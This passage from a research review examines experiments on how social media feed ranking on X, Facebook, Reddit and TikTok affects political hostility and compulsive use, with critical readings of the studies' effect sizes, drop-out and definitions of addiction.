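Compliance is a smaller concern, because non-compliance would normally shrink an effect rather than create one. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Some may have exaggerated, since they were being paid to comply, but the extension recorded 89% on the correct feed, though it covered only people willing to install it and only the times they ran it on a desktop computer.

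Drop-out could have biased the results more. Among people told to change feeds, 22.7% left the study, compared with 20.9% of those told to keep theirs. If the same gap existed among chronological users and the most extreme people accounted for it, it could have moved the issue index by roughly 0.055 s.d. in either direction. Even if drop-out inflated the estimate by that much, an effect of about 0.07 s.d. would remain, before allowing for sampling error. The researchers calculated Lee bounds and concluded that drop-out did not produce the results.

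Participants also knew which feed they had, and only some had to change a setting. But the inconvenience is unlikely to explain the shift in opinion, because people who switched the algorithm off also had to change a setting and their opinions stayed the same.

### What has changed on X since 2023

The experiment ended about ten months before Elon Musk, X's owner, endorsed Trump in July 2024. The algorithmic feed still favoured the right later that year. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024. A language model operated each account, choosing which posts to like and whom to follow based on one of 14 political and demographic profiles. The algorithmic feed showed both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts more right-leaning content than the chronological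 feed did. It did not significantly increase left-leaning content overall, and it showed right-leaning accounts less of that content.

The audit began on the day of the 2024 presidential election, which Trump won, so the tilt it found may have been unusually strong. But it makes it less likely that the conservative tilt Gauthier and colleagues found was limited to the summer of 2023.

X has since replaced much of the system. According to PPC Land, the code released in January 2026 relies on a model built on Grok, the AI system integrated into X, instead of hand-written ranking features. This change would not necessarily remove a political tilt. An expert statement in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that populist and right-wing accounts attract a disproportionate share of reactions, so a model trained on reactions would favour them even without instructions. Walter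 Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome told Science Media Centre Spain that engagement ranking could favour other political camps in countries where they attract more attention.

Other changes could affect the role of new follows. According to Hutchinson's *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (2026), in July X began boosting posts between people who follow each other. This may leave less room for strangers' posts, so users may discover fewer activists to follow. In October, Musk said X was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Such models might favour long news articles or gripping arguments, but no published trial has measured their effect on opinions.

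X has also changed the comparison feed. In late 2025, it began using Grok to rank the "Following" tab by predicted engagement, with chronological order still available as an option, Social Media Today reported. By February 2026, that option had become harder to reach in the phone apps, though the website still offered it, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Repeating the experiment today by assigning people to the two tabs would, by default, compare two ranked feeds. To reproduce the 2023 comparison, researchers would have to make sure participants selected chronological order and kept it on their phones.

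## Does re-ranking a feed change hostility between political camps?

When Gauthier and colleagues switched X's algorithm on or off, hostility between the parties did not measurably change. But switching feeds also changes how much news, entertainment and material from strangers people see. If only hostile political posts affect how people feel about the other party, those other changes could dilute or offset the effect. Piccardi and colleagues instead moved only the hostile posts. *Science* published the final version of their experiment in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

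### How the extension moves a post

The 2024 preprint describes what happens between X's server and the participant's screen:

1. The extension intercepts the feed in batches of about 35 posts, including five adverts.
2. A small, fast language model picks out the political posts in about half a second.
3. GPT-3.5, a larger model, scores each political post from 0 to 8 by how many of the eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content it contains. Posts that score at least four count as hostile. Stanford University (2025) gives calls to jail the other party's supporters as an example.
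4. To reduce hostility, the server moves each hostile post down by its position × its score × 10 places. A post in third place with a score of 4 drops 120 places. Participants could still scroll down to it, but half of them viewed fewer than 94 posts a day.
5. To increase hostility, the server instead adds a hostile post at a random position, about once every 30 posts. It draws the post from the 100 highest-scoring ones that X had recommended to other participants of the same political leaning in the past 24 hours.

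Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team demoted posts rather than deleting them because of concerns about censorship.

### Warmer feelings, and less anger in the moment

Participants kept their usual feed for three days and then had the altered one for seven. The researchers surveyed them the next day. They also placed short questions in the feed, on yellow cards that looked like posts. Scales below run from 0 to 100, and the brackets give 95% intervals for the difference from the control group.

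| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the trial | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

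The effect on warmth did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. Neither change to the feed affected how calm or excited people felt.

The yellow cards appeared just after the place where a hostile post was or would have been. So in the experiment that reduced hostility, people in the control group had often just read a hostile post when they answered, while people in the treatment group had not. The differences in anger and sadness are best understood as immediate reactions. The groups did not differ significantly when the final survey asked how often people had felt these emotions over the past week. The change in warmth did last until the next day, but the researchers did not measure it after that.

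The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Based on a pilot study with 70 people, the team had calculated a 95% chance of detecting an effect of 2 degrees. The intervals turned out wider than planned and imply a chance of only about 50%, so the estimates may well be exaggerated. Still, two experiments with separate participants and opposite treatments both produced the predicted result. If adding and demoting hostile posts have equal and opposite effects, combining the two experiments gives an effect of 2.3 degrees, with an interval of about 0.8 to 3.8, so a true effect of one degree would fit the data.

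The two treatments also changed exposure to hostile posts by very different amounts. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, about 11% of them hostile. One treatment cut the number of hostile posts people saw by 91%, or roughly 15 a day, and the other raised it by 23%, or roughly four a day. Yet the effects on warmth were about the same size. The added posts may have had more influence because the server chose them from the most hostile available, but the estimates are imprecise enough that the similarity could be due to chance.

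Outside experts disagree about how these results fit with the Meta trials. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo says the results appear to contradict Meta's. Walter Quattrociocchi argues that they help to reconcile the evidence, because changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while changing the amount of animosity in it has a measurable effect. His reading fits the like-minded trial on Facebook well, which greatly changed which side's posts people saw but barely reduced uncivil content.

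### Three years of change in one week?

The preprint equates the gain of 2.11 degrees with reversing about three years of growing partisan animosity in the United States, which implies a national trend of about 0.7 degrees a year. The comparison gives a sense of scale but is easy to misread.

Equating the 2.11-degree effect with three years of the national trend in political hostility hides the margin of error, since the interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees translates into anything from about ten weeks to nearly six years. It also compares a lasting change in the population with a shift that researchers measured one day after the treatment ended. The effect cannot be read as a constant weekly rate, because a year of re-ranking would then add 110 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The national trend also has many possible causes, so an effect as large as three years of it does not show that feeds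 caused those three years of change.

The setting probably favoured a large effect. The researchers recruited people between 7 July and 14 August 2024, when Joe Biden left the presidential race and a gunman shot at Donald Trump. They also excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political, about a quarter of those they screened. People with less political feeds, or in less eventful months, would have had fewer hostile posts for the re-ranking to move down.

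### Five other rankings, for six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether such an effect would appear over a longer period and on other platforms. Stray and colleagues held a competition for ranking ideas, chose three entries and added two rankings of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension applied one of the five rankings to each treated participant's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, while 2,729 people in the control group kept the default rankings.

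| Ranking | What it did | People | Affective polarisation, s.d. (95% interval) | Minutes a day on Facebook | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | 1,312 | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and also lowered insults, threats and moral outrage | 1,400 | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.37 | +0.48 |
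| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy expectations of each party | 1,391 | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | −0.46 | +0.36 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that should appeal to both parties | 1,433 | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | +0.06 | −0.51 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied slant | 1,444 | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.38 | +0.19 |

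Across all five, the index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 s.d. (interval 0.003 to 0.051). The index combines ratings of the two parties with how comfortable people are having friends in each. Treated participants seem to have become warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, though neither change was significant alone. The gap between the two ratings, which averaged about 40 degrees, shrank by 1.5 degrees, but this was significant only at the 10% level (interval for the change −3.0 to 0.1). The comparison with two and a half years of national change is therefore less certain than the result for the index.

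Only Add News and the ranking that also lowered toxic posts had individually significant effects. Their p-values are about 0.01, close to the threshold under a strict correction for five tests. The trial was too small to show that these two rankings work better than the other three. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, finds it most striking that all five estimates point the same way. But all five comparisons use the same control group, so if that group became slightly more hostile for some other reason, all five rankings would look beneficial.

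The researchers found no significant effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence and estimates of how far the other side supports it. General trust in people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. News knowledge did not change on average, even with Add News, but it fell by about 0.15 standard deviations among people who did not identify as Democrats. The rise of 0.05 standard deviations among Democrats was not significant.

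Users also rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something "bad for the world". Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. Add News, which reduced hostility the most, also reduced satisfaction the most. The team suggests that news can be upsetting, and that posts from unfamiliar accounts may have replaced material people valued.

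### Did people use the platforms less?

Stray and colleagues report that time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. They conclude that less divisive ranking need not conflict with a platform's business.

Those headline figures seem to describe only two of the five rankings. They match the separate estimates for the two bridging rankings to within a thousandth of a minute, but the other three rankings had different effects. Diverse Approval clearly reduced time on X, and a simple average of all five gives an increase there of only about 0.13 minutes a day. This may be because the bridging rankings started about a month earlier. The statistical model compares treated users with control users at the same stage and on the same date, so the later rankings may have had no matching control users in the pooled calculation. The polarisation result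 does not have this problem, because it is close to the average of the five estimates.

The evidence from the other X experiment is mixed too. The preprint by Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. In the published version, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Lowering hostility may reduce how much people use a platform, but the reduction seems small and may depend on what replaces the hostile posts.

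### Ranking for common ground

"Bridging" has two meanings in this research, and the trial tested both. One is approval from people who usually disagree with each other. X's Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts, and Polis, an online tool for public consultations, both rely on this idea. A feed that uses it should rank a post that both parties find worthwhile above one that delights one party and annoys the other.

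Diverse Approval imitated such a system by using a language model to estimate how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find each post, on a scale from 1 to 5. The lower of the two ratings became the post's score, and a post needed at least 3 to pass. A post rated 5 and 2 would fail, while one rated 3 and 4 would pass.

The other meaning concerns how a post is written. The two Uprank rankings scored each post on respect, curiosity, compassion, reasoning, personal stories and shared interests, regardless of who would approve of the post. The simpler one ranked posts by their average score on these six qualities. The other subtracted from that average half the average score for divisive techniques, such as stereotyping and fearmongering, and half the average score for toxic content, such as insults and threats.

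Suppose a heartfelt but furious post averages 0.5 on the good qualities and 0.4 on both groups of bad ones, while a mild post averages 0.3 and 0.05. The simpler ranking uses only the good qualities, so it puts the furious post first, by 0.5 to 0.3. The other subtracts the bad average from the good one, so it puts the mild post first, by 0.25 to 0.1. This may be why only the version that penalised bad qualities had a significant effect, although the difference between the versions could also be due to chance.

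Of the five rankings, Diverse Approval was the closest to the method behind Community Notes, and it had the smallest estimated effect. Stafford, however, describes Uprank Bridging as a search for posts with cross-party endorsement, and counts the results as another success for the Community Notes method. Community Notes uses real ratings from people with different views, whereas Diverse Approval used a model's guesses, which the researchers had not systematically checked against people's opinions. Its small effect therefore doesn't show that cross-party approval fails as a ranking signal.

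### Who stayed, and how little of their feed changed

Nearly half of the people who installed the extension removed it within a week, but this did not bias the comparison between groups. Everyone kept their normal ranking for at least the first 14 days, so people who left in the first week could not have been reacting to a re-ranked feed.

Missing surveys are a bigger concern. Only 53% of the remaining participants completed a survey after treatment began, and only 3,739 people answered the last one, in January 2025. Completion rates in the treatment and control groups differed by just 0.3 percentage points, but in the worst case, calculated with Lee bounds, that gap could shift the result by about 0.016 s.d., more than half of the effect. Stray and colleagues found no sign that different kinds of people had dropped out of the two groups, which makes the worst case unlikely.

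The extension worked only in desktop browsers, where participants averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and under two on Reddit. About half reported using social media for more than 90 minutes a day. The trial therefore re-ranked only a small part of what most participants saw, and the same rankings on phones might have a larger effect.

The results also don't show that re-ranking works on every platform. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before treatment, polarisation fell by 0.015 s.d., which was not statistically significant. This is consistent with either an equal effect on every platform or an effect that came mostly from X.

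### Slanted recommendations and the pull of extreme posts

Changing a feed's political slant seems to affect attitudes less than changing its hostility. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, gave people slanted video recommendations in YouTube-style experiments and found little change in their attitudes. Stray and colleagues warn that studies on simulated platforms may not reflect ordinary use. Brief exposure to videos from one side is also weak evidence about the effects of months of exposure, or of posts that attack the other side.

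Slanted ranking can still change what people read. For *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news site to observe this. Each participant saw ten articles about the same event, by outlets ranging from far left to far right, clicked on one, and then said whether they would like or share it. Each choice changed the ranking for later participants.

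In an initial experiment that ranked articles at random for 432 people, moving an article up one place raised its chance of a click by about 9%. People also preferred articles from their own side. Nearly half of those with the strongest views liked or shared articles, compared with 30–40% of others.

The main experiment, with 1,534 people, compared two ways of turning these choices into a ranking. In the neutral version, every click counted as one point and everyone saw the same list. In the engagement version, an article that a reader would like or share earned 101 points instead of one, and left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers each saw a list based only on their own group's choices.

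Suppose ten right-leaning readers click a moderate article and three of them would like or share it, while eight click an extreme article and four of them would like or share it. The neutral version counts only clicks, so the moderate article ranks higher, by 10 points to 8. The engagement version adds 100 points for each like or share, so the extreme article ranks higher, by 408 to 310, and its higher position then attracts clicks from less extreme readers.

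The engagement version raised clicks on extreme articles from the reader's own side by about 20%, mostly replacing clicks on centrist ones. Each click depends on earlier ones, so only the separate rankings count as independent observations. Each version had just three rankings per topic, too few for a significance test within a topic, although extreme reading rose in all four topics. The experiment also changed personalisation and the engagement reward together. In simulations that varied them separately, personalisation had a stronger effect on the gap between the two sides' reading.

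D'Ignazi and colleagues measured only what people clicked and did not test whether their views changed. Their experiment shows how engagement ranking could fill a feed with more extreme material, and the re-ranking trials show that some material of this kind can change people's feelings. Neither shows how much engagement ranking changes feelings in this way on a real platform.

### How much has the platforms' own ranking done?

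Stafford infers from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge that platform algorithms "tend to be polarising by default". The trial can't establish this, because it did not include a feed without engagement ranking. If the gap between people's ratings of the two parties averaged 40 degrees with a platform's usual ranking and 38.5 with a better one, the trial's result would be a 1.5-degree reduction whether the gap with a chronological feed was 37, 40 or 42 degrees. The platform's usual ranking would have added 3 degrees to the gap in the first case, added none in the second and removed 2 in the third.

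Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed, but they measured people's immediate reactions to posts, not lasting attitudes. A rough estimate of the lasting effect has to combine how much hostile material the ranking adds with how much that material changes people's attitudes.

Suppose, for illustration, that X's ranking shows people 50% more hostile posts than a chronological feed would. Removing the excess would cut their exposure by a third. In one experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, a 91% cut raised warmth by 2.11 degrees, so in proportion a cut of a third would raise it by about 0.8 degrees. Their other experiment suggests a much larger effect. A 23% increase lowered warmth by 2.48 degrees, so in proportion a 50% increase would lower it by about 5.4 degrees.

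If ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 25 points, these effects are about 0.03 and 0.21 standard deviations. The feed-switching trials could easily have missed the smaller effect, but they should have detected the larger one, and they found no effect. Either the ranking adds fewer hostile posts than assumed in this example, or their effect is smaller than estimated or does not grow in proportion to their number.

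## What is compulsive use, and how much of social media use is compulsive?

A feed may keep people scrolling for longer than they want even if it doesn't change their political views. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the impulsive self continues sessions that the reflective self would have ended. Measuring how often this happens requires a definition of compulsive use, and clinicians and economists define it differently.

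### Two meanings of addiction

Clinicians look for damage to a person's life. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder as an addiction because some people keep gambling despite serious harm and find it hard to stop. The World Health Organization's equivalent, the ICD-11, also includes gaming disorder. Neither manual lists social media addiction, although *Problematic gaming, problematic social media use, and psychological well-being in adolescents* mentions that it might fit an ICD-11 category for other addictive behaviours.

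Economists look for people who act against their own plans. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief, defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, where use today raises use later, and self-control problems, where people use more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. The two reinforce each other, because an unplanned hour today strengthens the urge tomorrow. Habit formation alone need not be bad, since people also form habits by learning to enjoy something.

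These definitions identify different people. Someone who scrolls for twenty minutes past bedtime every night and regrets it has a self-control problem but probably no disorder. A psychiatrist might diagnose a disorder in a teenager who is failing at school because they spend fifty hours a week on an app. If the teenager is happy with those fifty hours, an economist would find no self-control problem.

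### Payments and time limits

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured both parts of the economic definition in an experiment with 1,933 American adults between March and July 2020. Participants installed an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app they had open, but not what they were viewing in it. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these in total.

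The researchers offered a random quarter of participants a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, up to $150. This group learned about the bonus three weeks before it began.

Separately, a random 60% of participants got a feature for setting daily time limits on their apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When time ran out, a fifth of this group could extend the limit immediately, while the others had to wait up to 20 minutes or could not extend it at all. Using the feature was optional and unpaid.

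The bonus cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, the bonus group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks for 12 minutes less. Participants no longer had a financial reason to limit their use, so the remaining reduction is evidence of habit formation.

The limits cut use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, though people spent 12 of those minutes on other phone apps instead. A person with no self-control problem would have little reason to set a limit that cuts into their normal use, but 89% of the group did so at some point and 78% still had such a limit in the final three weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. The surveys guided people through choosing limits, and Allcott and colleagues expect the feature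 would have had less effect without that help.

### From 22 minutes to 31% of use

To estimate how much use self-control problems cause in the long run, Allcott and colleagues built a model in which each experimental result determines one quantity:

- **Response to price.** The bonus of $2.50 an hour cut use by 55.9 minutes a day. In proportion, a cut of one hour a day would take about $2.68 an hour.
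- **Temptation.** The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks. A charge of 2.68 × 24.3/60 = $1.09 an hour would have had the same effect, so the model values temptation at $1.09 an hour.
- **Habit.** The bonus effect fell from 55.9 minutes to 19.2 and then to 12.3. The first drop implies that each minute cut in one three-week period removes 0.34 minutes (19.2 ÷ 55.9) from the next. The later drop implies that about 30% of a habit survives from one period to the next.
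- **Naivety.** The control group used the apps for 6.1 minutes a day more than they had predicted. At the same $2.68, this means that people fail to foresee about $0.27 of the $1.09, or a quarter of their temptation.
- **Inattention to habit.** People could have made the bonus easier to earn by cutting down before it started. The model predicts an early cut of 16 minutes a day for someone who takes full account of habit, but the researchers found only about 2 minutes in the second half of the waiting period. Participants had correctly predicted that the bonus would have lasting effects, so they seem to have understood the habit without acting on it.

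Without temptation, use would immediately fall by 24.3 minutes a day, and the habit would then weaken. A lasting cut of one minute lowers later use by 0.34 minutes, then by another 0.10, then 0.03 and so on, for a total of about 0.49. That reduction weakens the habit further, which gives:

long-run cut = 24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

Dividing 48 by the original 153 minutes gives 31%.

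Half of this figure comes from the habit part of the model, but the limits group did not behave as that part predicts. If limits remove temptation and habits then weaken, the limits should have reduced use more over time. The model's parameters imply a cut of about 41 minutes a day by the last three weeks of the study. Instead, the measured effect shrank slightly over time, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and suggest that motivation to use the limits may have faded, or that habits respond differently to limits and payments.

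The true share could also be higher than 31%. The main estimate assumes that the limits removed all temptation, but people often extended them, and most of the team's alternative assumptions give larger effects. The 16% reduction is more certain because the researchers observed it directly.

### What the 31% leaves out

The 31% is a share of minutes, not the share of users who are addicted. According to Allcott and colleagues, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

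The estimate also excludes TikTok and predates most of the growth of short videos on other platforms. The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and 88% of participants said the pandemic had increased their phone use, although they reported a similar wish to cut down for 2019. The participants were aged 18 to 64 and had responded to adverts on Facebook and Instagram. They were younger, more educated and more often female than American adults overall, and weighting the results to correct for such differences raises the estimate.

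The 31% also does not isolate the effect of ranking. A limit on Facebook blocks friends' messages and event invitations as well as the ranked feed, and a limit on a browser blocks the whole web. People could also overuse a chronological feed. Trials that switch personalisation off come closer to measuring the effect of ranking.

### What overuse costs

Allcott and colleagues also estimate what the excess use costs users in dollars, measured as how much less it is worth to them than whatever else they would have done. This loss rises from almost nothing for the first excess minute to $1.09 an hour, the full strength of the temptation, for the last, so it averages about $0.55 an hour.

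- Per day, the loss is 24.3/60 hours × $1.09 ÷ 2, or about $0.22.
- Over three weeks, it is $0.22 × 21, or $4.62.
- Over a year, it is about $80 per person.
- For 254 million American social media users, it is about $20.3 billion a year.

The original paper used 240 million users and calculated a national total of $19.2 billion. The $4.62 is close to the $4.20 that people would give up to keep the limits, which is somewhat reassuring because the two figures come from different measurements. But the national total assumes that the average American user loses as much as the average participant. It also uses the immediate 24 minutes instead of the long-run 48, because the experiment could not show whether months of lighter use would give people peace of mind or make them miss their friends.

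The $20.3 billion loss, which covers all six kinds of app, is small compared with most estimates of what people gain from a single platform. The 2026 brief cites estimates that one platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) cites an estimate of $372 billion a year for Facebook, though this is based on people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would probably be lower if it included lighter users. The loss is about 5% of the Facebook estimate and about 40% of the $50 billion estimate. People can therefore waste a lot of time on an app and still be better off with it than without it.

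The effects on well-being were also small. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, but this was only marginally significant after correcting for multiple tests. The limits raised the index by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not significant. Most of the improvement came from better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment significantly changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

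The brief compares this with deactivation experiments, in which similar indices improved by 0.09 s.d. after four weeks without Facebook and by about 0.05 s.d. after a longer break from Facebook or Instagram in 2020. Participants in all these studies knew what they had given up, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

### How many users are addicted?

Psychologists usually measure social media addiction with questionnaires. The Bergen scale, one of the most widely used, asks people to rate from 1 to 5 how often they experience six symptoms: preoccupation with social media, needing to use it more and more, using it to change their mood, distress without it, conflict with other parts of life, and failed attempts to cut down. *Beyond problematic social media use and the brain* explains that these symptoms come from research on substance addiction.

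The share of people who count as addicted depends heavily on the cut-off. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) required a score of at least 3 on four of the six questions. In *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026) cite a suggested cut-off of 24 points out of 30. Someone who answers 3 to every question meets the first cut-off but, with 18 points, falls well short of the second.

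| People | What counted as addiction | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,590 TikTok users in the US and Europe | At least 3 on four of six Bergen questions | 23% |
| The same TikTok users | Agreed that they were addicted | 17% |
| 380 American Instagram users | Symptoms suggesting a risk of addiction | 2% |
| The same Instagram users | At least somewhat agreed that they were addicted | 18% |
| University students in 51 studies | Various questionnaires | 18% |
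| Adolescents in international surveys | Questionnaire criteria for problematic use | About 10% |

The figure for students comes from a meta-analysis cited in *Physical activity and social media addiction*. Xie and colleagues report estimates for the general population ranging from 3.5% to 25%. Some cut-offs determine in advance what share of people will count as addicted. *Bullying, cyberbullying, and social network addiction among adolescents*, a study of Omani schools, placed roughly the top quarter of its sample in the "high addiction" group, so about 25% would have qualified however the pupils behaved. The study cautions that being in this group is not a diagnosis.

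The Instagram figures come from research by Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, who concluded that users overestimate their own addiction (Nature Asia, *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction*, 2025). The researchers attribute this to how people talk about social media. They found 4,383 articles that mentioned "social media addiction" in three years of American news coverage, and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". In a separate sample of 824 users, those prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed themselves and the platform more.

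The TikTok survey complicates the claim that users overestimate their addiction. Almost the same share of people called themselves addicted in both studies, but only 2% of Instagram users met the questionnaire's criteria, compared with 23% of TikTok users. The TikTok figure was higher than the share who called themselves addicted. The users and the apps differed, so TikTok may really cause more symptoms. But the gap could also come largely from the cut-offs, and with a loose enough cut-off Instagram users would appear to underestimate their addiction.

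Anderson and Wood also attribute most excessive use to habit rather than addiction. Economists count habit formation as one of the two parts of addiction, so this view conflicts less with the economists' results than it seems to.

### Diagnosis by interview and from TikTok records

Clinical interviews can check for impairment that a short questionnaire may miss. Xie and colleagues compared 81 Chinese patients aged 12 to 19, who used social media for at least 40 hours a week, with 81 regular users and 81 people who did not use it regularly. Psychiatrists had diagnosed the patients using adapted ICD-11 criteria for gaming disorder. The researchers then tested the nine criteria that the DSM-5 proposes for gaming. Requiring five of the nine for a diagnosis correctly identified 79 of the 81 patients and wrongly flagged 13 of the other 162 people.

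The test was 94% accurate, but the study compared severe cases with mostly healthy teenagers, and it would do worse as a screen for the general population. Suppose 50 of 1,000 teenagers have the disorder. At the same error rates, the test would find about 49 of them and flag about 76 of the other 950, so most of the teenagers it flagged would not have the disorder. The agreement between two adapted gaming definitions also doesn't establish whether heavy social media use should count as a separate disorder.

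Yang and colleagues tried to identify addicted users from their behaviour. They collected TikTok viewing records from 107 of their survey participants and compared three groups. The "highly likely addicted" group included anyone who met the Bergen cut-off or called themselves addicted.

| Average in TikTok records | Highly likely addicted (39 people) | Less likely addicted (33 people) |
|---|---|---|
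| Viewing time per day | 1 hour 27 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Length of a session | 8.6 minutes | 8.1 minutes |
| Gap between sessions | 4.0 hours | 9.1 hours |
| Share of viewing between 6 am and 6 pm | 44% | 51% |
| Share of videos watched to the end | 29% | 29% |

The groups differed mainly in how often they came back to the app, and hardly at all in how long they stayed each time. A tool that interrupts long sessions might therefore miss much of the behaviour these users worry about.

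The differences were too small to diagnose individuals. The best models identified the highly likely addicted group with an F1 score of at least 0.55. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged people who belong to the group with the share of the group that is flagged. Flagging all 107 people would score 0.53, so a model near 0.55 is barely better than flagging everyone. TikTok has more detailed data and might do better, but viewing records don't show whether someone wanted to stop or what they neglected while watching.

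### Does TikTok use resemble a drug addiction?

Researchers can test for some features of drug addiction without relying on people's descriptions of themselves. Addicted people often want a drug more and more without enjoying it more, and keep seeking it after it has lost its appeal. Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues, in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, looked for these features in two experiments where participants repeatedly chose whether to work for time on TikTok. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much participants wanted the app, and asked them separately how much they enjoyed it.

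In the first experiment, 95 young adults worked to earn time on either TikTok or Netflix. They wanted TikTok no more than Netflix. The gap between wanting and enjoyment was larger for TikTok, as addiction theory predicts. But the theory attributes the gap to stronger wanting, and here it was larger only because people enjoyed TikTok less.

The second experiment compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who said they did not. They worked sometimes for access to the normal app and sometimes for a black-and-white version with no sound. People enjoyed the altered version far less, but their estimated wanting did not fall. This gap could be a sign of compulsion, but it was no larger among those who felt addicted, and if anything their wanting responded more to the loss of colour and sound. None of the three measures was related to Bergen scores in either experiment.

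These results count against the idea that people who feel addicted to TikTok have something like a drug addiction, but they are far from conclusive. The evidence that the two groups wanted TikTok equally was weak, because the data were only about 1.5 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Netflix also recommends videos and plays the next episode automatically, so equal wanting could mean that both services have a similar pull. Gunschera and colleagues add that they did not test other features of addiction, such as strong reactions to cues or difficulty holding back a response.

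People may have trouble controlling their use even if further tests find no resemblance to drug addiction. The participants who set limits in 2020 were trying to keep from using apps more than they had planned, and they could have that problem without the brain changes that drugs cause.

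## How much does personalised ranking add to compulsive use?

The estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use covers whole apps, not just their ranking. In trials that switch off personalisation, participants keep the app and its endless supply of videos, but the software stops choosing videos to suit each viewer. In the largest such trial, Kalra's in India, people spent 35% less time on the app, but the lost time included viewing that they were happy with.

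A fall in screen time after personalisation is removed doesn't show whether personalisation was adding to compulsive use. Suppose someone means to watch for 30 minutes a day, but watches for 60 with personalisation and 40 without it. If they still mean to watch for 30 once it is removed, their unwanted viewing has fallen from 30 minutes to 10, so personalisation was adding to a compulsion. But if the app has become so dull that they now mean to watch for only 10, their unwanted viewing is still 30 minutes, and they have lost 20 minutes that they used to want. Researchers could tell these cases apart by asking people each morning how long they plan to watch, or by testing whether people with a personalised feed are keener to set time limits.

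### Switching personalisation off on TikTok

*For you vs. for everyone* (2025), a study from the University of Amsterdam, followed 88 TikTok users for two weeks. They kept their usual feed for the first week and used a less personalised one for the second. They answered a survey every day and sent in screenshots of their usage data, so the time measurements did not depend on memory. In the second week they opened TikTok less often and spent less time on it. They also reported more control over their use and less enjoyment of it.

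No group kept the usual feed for both weeks, so the change of feed may not explain the whole difference. Answering daily questions about TikTok or having a busier second week could also have made people cut down. Participants also knew that their feed had changed, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

The increase in reported self-control suggests that people were doing less of what they regretted, while the drop in reported enjoyment suggests that the app had become worse. Both can be true, because a duller app is less tempting and easier to close.

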